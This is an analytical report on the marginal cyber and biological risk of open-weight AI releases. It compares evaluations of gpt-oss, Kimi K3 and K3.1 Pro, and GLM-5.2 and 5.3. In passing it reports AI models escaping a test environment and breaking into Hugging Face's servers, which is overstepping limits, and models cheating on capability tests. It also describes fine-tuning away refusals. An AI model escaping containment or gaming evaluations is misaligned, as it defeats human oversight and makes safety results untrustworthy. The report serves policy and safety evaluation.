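Another reply is to fix the baseline, for instance at the tools available in 2023. If the limit were 10% above that level, the fourth release in the example would exceed it, since four increases of 3% add nearly 13%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that companies or regulators need such a stable limit before marginal comparisons can be safe. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a fixed standard may hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead. It would also stop the fourth developer in the example while the first three models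 stayed in circulation, which is awkward if the fourth model is no more dangerous than they are.

Risk can also fall between releases. If each of ten releases raised risk by 3%, and defenders then reduced it by 3% each time, it would end about 1% below where it started. The 2025 safety report accepts that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve, but evidence is needed to show whether defenders keep up.

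A developer can report more than one comparison instead of choosing one, as OpenAI did when it measured its gpt-oss models against both a closed model and other open models.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Much of the disagreement about the marginal risk of open weights comes from people answering different questions. In the next table, which again uses invented numbers, expected harm after a new open-weight release is 132 units a year.

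| Baseline | Expected harm in the baseline | Increase to 132 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other open-weight models | 130 | 1.5% | What does this release change? |
| Public closed models, but no open ones | 120 | 10% | What has publishing weights changed so far? |
| No AI | 100 | 32% | What has AI changed so far? |

People who quote 1.5% and 32% can seem to contradict each other even if they agree on every fact, because all three figures describe the same situation. The formula for the marginal risk of one release uses the first row, because other open models would exist without that release. But the first row would show a much larger increase for a model well ahead of its open rivals.

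The second row is more relevant to a lawmaker considering limits on all open-weight models. But a new law could not bring harm back down to 120, because people would keep the copies they have. It could only prevent future increases, which depend on how much better the next open models are and how soon attackers could get similar help from closed ones.

The real numbers for such a table don't exist. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with a baseline, and that a comparison on the day of release can miss later harm because users go on to fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add relative to closed ones. That uncertainty weakens confident claims of small and large harm equally.

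### Who makes the case in 2026

The broadest appeal came from industry. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, asks American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed by August 3. The signatories include Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

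The letter says that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. Its safety arguments are that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that many outside researchers can find and repair a model's weaknesses, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. These are reasons to expect benefits that offset the harm, but the letter doesn't estimate how large the harm is.

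Its other arguments are that open weights lower prices, increase competition, reduce dependence on one supplier and support American leadership. These may be good reasons to publish weights, but they have no bearing on how much open models help attackers. Many signatories also sell chips, cloud services or software that become more valuable when models are free.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to businesses, relies even more on commercial arguments. Dille (2026) reported on December 2, in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, that the group had asked lawmakers to protect access and stressed benefits such as lower AI costs across industries. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, had made the case in August in BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026). She accepted that criminals can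 misuse open models, as they can closed ones, and asked governments to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". Under that rule, a company would answer for how it uses a model, whether or not the weights are public. The rule works for a bank that deploys a model carelessly but does less about an anonymous attacker, whose conduct is already illegal and whom the police may never find.

Others defend open weights by pointing to competition with China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes legal protection for open weights, arguing that Chinese laboratories have become the world's default suppliers of them. American restrictions would prevent less harm if foreign developers published similar models anyway. That point is relevant to marginal risk, unlike the wish for American companies to lead the market.

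Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre that usually favours markets over regulation, rejects the claim that free models will destroy investment in better ones. Stout argues that customers will keep paying for the best models if they value them, and that if they don't, that is ordinary competition. Citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, Stout says closed developers should show that they can contain their own systems before they ask governments to restrict everybody else's. Stout also opposes export controls on weights, and argues that billions of devices need cheap local protection that expensive subscriptions can't provide.

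Stout therefore wants governments to focus on the companies that sell access to models, since these companies can see suspicious accounts and patterns of use. That would help against attackers who use a hosted model, open or closed, but not against those who run private copies. The proposal is therefore adequate only if private copies add little to what attackers could do anyway.

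## The case for deciding release model by model

How much a private copy adds depends on the model, so supporters of case-by-case release want developers to test each model before publishing its weights, and to open it only as far as the results justify. Özcan and colleagues call for openness "in proportion to demonstrated safety". They expect most models could stay open. The weights of riskier models with clear scientific value would go only to vetted researchers, and some future models might be too dangerous to share even with them.

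This approach shifts the burden of proof. In 2024 the American government left open weights alone because it lacked evidence of harm, whereas Özcan and colleagues want evidence of safety before each release. Such evidence is hard to provide. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe". Testers try a limited number of tasks over a few weeks, while people who download the model will try many more over years, with better tools. In practice, "demonstrated safety" can only mean that capable people tried hard to get dangerous results from a model and failed, so how hard they tried matters as much as the score.

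For now, each company decides for itself whether to release its models' weights. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. At about the same time, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. Özcan and colleagues use the two models to show how unevenly companies handle release. They acknowledge that general tests don't measure the dangers Anthropic had in mind, so R1 was not necessarily as risky as Opus 4.

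### Between full release and none

A developer with doubts about a model can delay publishing the weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, and British and American government testers examined the model in between, as NIST reports. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing and released it the next month. A longer delay would also let defenders use the hosted model to find and fix flaws before attackers had private copies. But users have to wait longer for the weights, and a delay achieves little if no test result could extend it. Moonshot, for example, had set its date before the government testers reported their results.

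Developers can also give the weights only to people they have checked. Özcan and colleagues point to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which share sensitive records with approved researchers who meet security standards. Specialists could then study and fine-tune a model that is too risky to publish. But a volunteer who maintains a small free program may have no institution to vouch for them. The arrangement also fails completely if one recipient leaks the weights, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

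Leaks are less likely if the weights stay on the developer's or a university's computers and approved researchers work with the model there. But these researchers lose much of what people want from open weights, such as running a model offline on confidential data for as long as they like. Somebody also has to pay to check applicants and maintain the machines.

A developer can also publish a weaker model and keep its best one closed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and its stronger model o3. Most users get a model good enough for everyday work, but the protection lasts only while the open models stay weak. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warned in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, that even small open models might eventually reach the level the company classes as high risk.

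Finally, a developer can leave risky material out of the training data. Someone who trains away a model's refusals regains only the skills the model already had, and teaching it a new subject is harder. Deciding what to leave out is difficult, though, because security knowledge overlaps with ordinary programming and is useful to defenders.

The effect may also be small. When training gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the material it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

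Licences do much less to stop attackers. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. It also requires commercial products with at least 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Companies that use the model internally face no such conditions. Terms like these mainly help Moonshot earn money and recognition from a model it gives away. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence.

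### Which attacker to test for

A test result means little unless the testers say whose misuse they are worried about, because the same model may help amateurs and organised groups to very different degrees.

In a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang found that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague or unstated. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before running any tests, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a drug trial. The description would cover six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

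If a company doesn't write down its assumptions about attackers before testing, it could respond to a worrying result by deciding that it had a less capable attacker in mind. Written assumptions also help outsiders compare companies' results. If one company tests its model with amateurs and another gives experts months to test its own, outsiders can't tell from the scores which model is more dangerous.

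Zhang does not settle how much risk is acceptable or how developers should stage a release. The six attributes make a result easier to interpret, but a developer still has to decide which results would stop publication.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is probably the fullest pre-release test of an open-weight model that a developer has published. Other companies had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because it measures only the model as released, and an attacker can train it further. They tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become after such training.

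The team imagined an attacker who knew how to train AI models, could collect specialised data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They did not specify how much time the attacker had. Acting as this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests. It then refused almost nothing and was about as capable as before. They also trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in computer security.

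The extra security training made little difference. gpt-oss's score on professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. The team also tested both models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack in several steps. Neither model completed any of them without hints. Other methods of improving gpt-oss's performance added at most four percentage points.

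Repeated attempts would have helped an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone searching downloaded source code for flaws can make that many attempts unnoticed, but on a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses that had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising ideas too early. The team concluded that more security practice could not fix these weaknesses. Developers have since made their models much better at long tasks of every kind, so the result gives little reassurance about newer models.

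Gpt-oss came closer to its rivals in biology. After the extra training, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed on the others. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web search. Without web search, at least one other open-weight model matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology.

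The study compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only in biology. In computer security, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, which was available only through OpenAI's service. The study therefore shows that gpt-oss was no better at attacks than a closed model that OpenAI supervised, but not how it compared with models that attackers could already run privately. The missing comparison probably mattered little in 2025, when o3 itself was far below OpenAI's high-risk level for cyberattacks, but it would matter a lot for a model that could carry out whole attacks.

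Some of the study's shortcuts made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to other models than it was. The team did not give the open-weight rivals the same extra training in biology, for instance, so those models' scores understated their worst-case risk. Other shortcuts may have understated the danger of gpt-oss. The security training used only 264 puzzles and no previously unknown flaws in real software, and a determined attacker might have built better tools around the model.

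OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, and Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) say that the results of their study contributed to the decision. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they concluded that "net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". Since then, people have published hundreds of versions of the model with the refusals removed, as the researchers had assumed they would.

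Özcan and colleagues objected in Transformer that OpenAI had measured gpt-oss against a baseline that was "a moving target", under its own rules and without outside oversight. SecureBio did run some of the biology tests with OpenAI, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave feedback, but OpenAI alone decided what result would be good enough. Wallace and colleagues shared the worry about the baseline, and advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

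The baseline for cyberattack capability did rise quickly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks. Closed models solved their first tasks on it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since solved some too. Requiring an open-weight model to be no better than the best closed model is therefore a much looser limit than it was when closed models solved none of these tasks.

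### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the "absolute frontier"

Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights. The model is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the extra training was making the model steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and the practice tasks, so it removed this material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

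Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, in which a model has three attempts to exploit each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software. Maier and Constantin give the scores:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

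Few developers publish a comparison of the same model with and without a safety measure. In this one, the measure had a modest effect. K3.1 Pro gained 48 points over K3 and would have gained 57 without the removal, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the improvement.

The model also failed at twice as many tasks, 19% instead of 9.5%. The higher failure rate could stop an attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw, but it does much less to stop one who would settle for any of a dozen.

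Most of the skill probably survived because a model acquires it by learning ordinary programming. If so, Moonshot could not have removed much more of it without making K3.1 Pro worse at programming.

An attacker may also be able to train the published model on security material and so restore what Moonshot removed. The two scores don't show how easy that would be, because both models were tested as Moonshot trained them. A worst-case test like OpenAI's would train K3.1 Pro on the missing material and measure how much of the 9.5 points it regained.

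The removal also hurts defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations check their own software, including old programs that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also somewhat worse at showing maintainers which flaws are urgent.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", where "absolute" means the best of all models, open or closed. It believes K3.1 Pro meets this aim because closed models that have been public for at least three months are still better at cyberattacks. But a skill that closed models have had for three months may still be newly available to an attacker who needs a private copy of the model.

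For that attacker, the best open-weight model is the more relevant limit. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro is also within that limit, since it scored lower than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The version trained without the removal would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model. The removal may therefore have kept Moonshot from raising the limit, although this rests on one company's test and a difference of less than five points.

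The aim of staying behind closed models also sets no fixed limit on how dangerous an open model can be. Each time Anthropic or OpenAI releases a stronger closed model, Moonshot can publish a stronger open one and still stay behind. For example, Kimi K3 could have been far more dangerous in July and still met the aim, because it scored 32.2% in the government testers' assessment of cyberattack ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

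Moonshot answers that capability should spread gradually so that defenders have time to prepare. Three months may be enough for the makers of a web browser, but not for a hospital with old equipment.

The scores come from a launch announcement, and Maier points out that outsiders could not check them. Since November 4, anyone with the hardware can test the published model, but repeating the comparison would also require Moonshot's internal test and the unpublished version of the model. No outside evaluator appears to have reported a cyber test of K3.1 Pro by early December; the government testers and Irregular both examined Kimi K3.

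### What other developers chose

Many developers have disclosed less than OpenAI or Moonshot. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, according to Transformer. Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, though that framework doesn't commit Meta to publishing one. The Chinese company Z.ai does not appear to have published anything comparable for GLM-5.2, although AISI tested it in 2026 and found it the best open-weight model at the time for cyber tasks. These companies may have tested their models privately, but outsiders can't tell a model that passed from one that was never tested.

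Alibaba launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A year earlier, Özcan and colleagues had described the company as mainly pursuing open weights. A company can charge more for a model that nobody else can host, so keeping a model closed is not in itself a sign of caution.

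Publishing a model's weights can also make commercial sense. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggested that open weights would spread Kimi K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computers and help it compete with American companies. Moonshot did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Because companies have commercial reasons both to publish and to withhold, a release decision alone shows little about how risky a company thinks its model is.

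### What a release rule has to settle in advance

A developer that chooses its standard after seeing the results can usually find one that its model meets. To prevent this, a release rule has to specify in advance the baseline, the threshold, who does the testing, and what happens if a rival publishes first.

Moonshot's scores show how much the baseline and threshold matter. The next table applies four possible rules to K3.1 Pro. The first is Moonshot's own, and the numerical limits in the last two are invented.

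| Rule | As published (81.0%) | Without the data removal (90.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Behind closed models that have been public for three months | Allowed, according to Moonshot | Unclear |
| No better than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (85.7%) | Allowed | Not allowed |
| At most 20 points better than Kimi K3 (33.3%) | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Never above 50% | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A developer could describe any of these rules as "testing before release", so a useful commitment would specify the models in the baseline, the date of the comparison, and whether closed models count. If the commitment allows only a small increase over the baseline, it also needs an upper limit, or many small increases will add up.

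The threshold should correspond to real-world harm. Nobody knows whether a model that solves 50% of Moonshot's tasks would cause serious harm, or whether one that solves 40% wouldn't. OpenAI instead defines its high-risk level by effects, as a significant increase in "existing risk vectors for severe harm". That is closer to what people care about, but it leaves OpenAI to judge which test scores would show such an increase. A developer could combine the two approaches by having experts investigate a model's likely effects once it reaches a set test score.

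Many large AI companies have already published safety policies of this kind, which commit them to specific precautions if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Zhang notes that nearly all of the policies cover cyberattacks, and that Anthropic kept its closed model Mythos from public release because of its cyber abilities. But nobody knows whether companies will keep these commitments when a rival is ahead. The thresholds also need regular review as defences change.

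The developer is the best-qualified tester because its staff know how to get the most out of the model, but it is also the least independent because it usually gains from publishing the model. Özcan and colleagues want government institutes such as AISI to develop common thresholds and testing methods. They also recommend safety cases, in which a developer makes precise claims about why a model is safe enough and supports each with evidence. Outside testers need the model early enough for their findings to affect the release decision.

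Thorough testing is also expensive. OpenAI used its best training methods and assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, and few universities or small companies could run such a test. A rule that required one for every model would leave open release to the largest companies. The rule could instead require a cheap screening test first, and a worst-case test only for models that do well on it. A public institute could run the expensive test for developers that can't afford it.

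Deciding model by model is hardest when a rival publishes first. If the rival's model is as capable and attackers can easily switch to it, holding back a similar one prevents little harm. But if every rival release automatically raises the limit on how capable a published model may be, the least careful developer sets the standard. A rule could require outside testers to confirm what the rival's model can do and that people can obtain and run it, and then allow the release of models only up to the confirmed level of capability.

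A developer could also keep its limit whatever its rivals do. It would lose users to them but would not add to the pressure on other companies to publish stronger models. Özcan and colleagues hope that common standards agreed between countries would spare developers this choice. No widely adopted standard existed when they wrote in July 2025, and if some major developers ignored one, the others would still face the same choice.

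## How far open models trail closed ones, and what they cost to run

A release rule that compares an open-weight model with closed ones only works if someone measures the capability gap between them, which testers usually express as a lag in months. AISI's first estimate for cyberattack skills, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

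### Britain's comparison

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen needed only a technical background, 25 needed one to three years' experience in security, 19 needed three to ten, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

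GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyberattacks. The lag of four to seven months therefore applies only to the best open-weight model of the time.

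AISI treats the cyber range as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan together. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, favoured a version of the second explanation in his newsletter Import AI (2026), writing that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones.

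The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model is released, then grows by a month every month until a better one comes out. AISI's method compares release dates, so it always gives the lag at its shortest.

### American tests of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, in per cent:

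| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported faults) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

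To turn scores like these into a single number, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing. It assumes that each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded results of many models. On its scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that solved half the tasks of a given difficulty would now solve about 91% of them. By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, a lag of four months, and GPT-5.2 in general ability, a lag of six months. But a single ability score cannot show that a model does well on short tasks and badly on long ones.

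PortBench is the most relevant of these tests to producing variants. CAISI gives the model a working command-line tool, asks it to rewrite the tool in a different programming language, and counts how many hidden checks the new version passes. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 43.8%, about half Mythos Preview's score. A program that fails most of its checks is seldom a usable replacement, although an average of 41.7% could include some complete successes. In mid-2026, closed models were much better at this kind of rewriting. The tools in the test are harmless, and nobody has published a similar comparison for attack software.

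GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 38 points on PortBench but by only 14 on SWE-Bench Verified. SWE-Bench is public, so its problems may be in models' training data, whereas CAISI has never published PortBench. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it clearly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own unpublished test.

CAISI's earlier work supports AISI's longer estimate of the lag in 2025. That November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, and found it worse at hacking and software tasks than even Opus 4, which was more than five months older. Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, which uses known software flaws, against Opus 4's 66.7%. But it beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics contests. The lag in general ability can therefore differ from the lag in hacking. The research group Epoch AI put the average general lag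 at four months from January 2026 onward.

### Kimi K3 and long attacks

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it in July 2026. NIST reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It fully completed one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models completed six and seven out of ten.

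The joint team's other test was ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Models earn credit for each stage they reach toward a full exploit, which lets the attacker run any code. Kimi K3 scored about 32% overall, all from partial progress. It produced no full exploits, while the leading closed models produced 20 on average. A partial exploit can still help an attacker skilled enough to finish it, but it is of little use to an amateur.

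The joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, although CAISI had published 21.4% two weeks earlier. Neither report explains the difference. CAISI gave its figure a margin of 0.9 points either way, so chance alone probably doesn't account for the difference, but a change in the set-up might. CAISI had rebuilt the test in Inspect, AISI's software for testing models, and allowed 300 messages per task. The joint report doesn't say whether the team used the same version and limit. The difference is small compared with Mythos Preview's lead of more than 30 points over GLM-5.2, but it equals about a third of Kimi K3's lead.

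Kimi K3 scored poorly on attack tests for a model that did so well on general ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on the answers of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would see few examples of such attacks. If this is right, such a gap lasts only until the developer trains directly on security tasks, as Z.ai did with its next model.

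Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and also found that it struggled most with long and open-ended work. The model solved several short tasks and at least one multi-stage attack, while GLM-5.2 had solved none of the multi-stage attacks. Kimi K3 made progress on tasks involving real software and hardware but completed none of them. Irregular concluded that the strongest closed models' remaining advantage came less from knowledge of security than from the ability to recover from setbacks and continue a long operation.

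### What a run costs

AISI compared prices in two ways. Its figures for short tasks cover only those that both models in a pair solved every time. Its figures for the cyber range give the cost of a run of 100 million tokens, whether or not the model completed the attack:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |
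| Short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Cyber-range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
| Cyber-range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |

The two open-weight models differ from each other more than GLM-5.2 differs from Opus. Publishing the weights lets other companies compete to host a model, which tends to lower its price, but the price also depends on the model's size and efficiency and on how much its developer wants to charge.

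These are the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker who wants privacy may pay much more. A hosting company's customers share the cost of a server, while someone who rents the whole machine pays for it even when it is idle. If a server large enough for such a model cost $30 an hour, a single 20-hour job would cost $600. If the attacker could run 50 such jobs at once without slowing them down, each would cost $12. Private use is therefore more economical for an organised group with many targets than for an amateur with one.

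Price per run also doesn't account for failures. If a closed model completes an attack in seven runs out of ten and an open-weight model in one, an attacker needs an average of 1.4 runs per completed attack with the closed model and 10 with the open-weight one. The open-weight model is cheaper per completed attack only if each run costs less than a seventh as much. If it can't complete the task at all, its price is irrelevant. AISI's per-task prices don't reflect failures because they cover only tasks that both models always solved.

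Open-weight models have nonetheless become cheap enough for some serious work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked out an attack on Firefox from published fixes for about $1,000 in computing costs, which a small criminal group could afford.

### Why months do not measure ability

A lag of four months means a larger difference in ability when models improve quickly. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. If open-weight models follow the same path some months later, the best closed model can complete tasks that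 are longer by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The next table compares METR's doubling time with a slower one, chosen for illustration.

| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times longer | 1.5 times longer |
| 7 months | 3.8 times longer | 2.0 times longer |
| 10 months | 6.9 times longer | 2.7 times longer |

At the faster doubling rate, a model seven months behind trails by more in ability than a model ten months behind at the slower rate. AISI's finding that the lag in months shrank between 2025 and 2026 therefore doesn't show that open-weight models came closer in ability. If progress sped up enough over that period, they fell further behind.

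METR's longest result for a public model was 27 hours. On the same assumptions, a model four months behind would manage tasks of about 12.5 hours, and one seven months behind about 7 hours.

These figures are rough. METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work, and attack skills may improve at a different rate. The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time throughout the lag and an equal lag for short and long tasks, but AISI found a longer lag on its cyber range than on its short tasks.

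Whether to measure the gap in time or in ability depends on the defender. A hospital with an old, unpatched system needs to know the date when open models will be good enough to break into it. For a company that defends itself with the newest closed models, the difference in ability matters more, because it measures how much better the company's tools are than those of an attacker limited to open weights.

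### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones had no defenders or security software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had also built in a route for the attack to follow. These conditions make every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. They may overstate the abilities of weaker models most, since a model that spends hours making mistakes would probably attract attention sooner.

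Other testing choices favoured the closed models. AISI did little to tune the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result, whereas a determined attacker could fine-tune a model or build better tools around it. AISI and CAISI also tested recent closed models with system-level safeguards off to measure their full capability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. A weaker open-weight model that rarely refuses may be more useful to an attacker whom those safeguards would stop.

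Some of the evidence is also thin. Moonshot was still hosting Kimi K3, which limited the tests the joint team could run, so they estimated the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which covers one component of one browser. AISI has not published the details behind its figure for 2025.

Models also sometimes cheat, reaching the right answer without doing the work. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular found cheating in GLM-5.3 too. Unless testers read the runs and discard such answers, a score can rise without any gain in skill.

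### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. It had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Estimates of its lag range from nothing to seven months:

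| Comparison | Who ran the test | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | Z.ai | None |
| Building complete exploits | Anthropic | Four to five months |
| Epoch AI's index of cyber tests | Epoch AI | Six to seven months |

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports scores on CyberGym of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, which is only one stage of an attack, and a company is likely to publicise the tests on which its model does best.

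Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Mythos Preview, announced in April, and found that both can build complete exploits without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the open-weight model as close to the closed one but not equal. Anthropic sells a competing product and has long warned about this kind of release, so it has reasons to stress the danger. But other results are consistent with its findings. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

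*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives the longest estimate, which combines several tests. It is probably the best of the estimates for overall attack skill, since a developer can more easily train a model for one test than for many. The lag seems to be shorter on exploit development, where Z.ai had concentrated its training.

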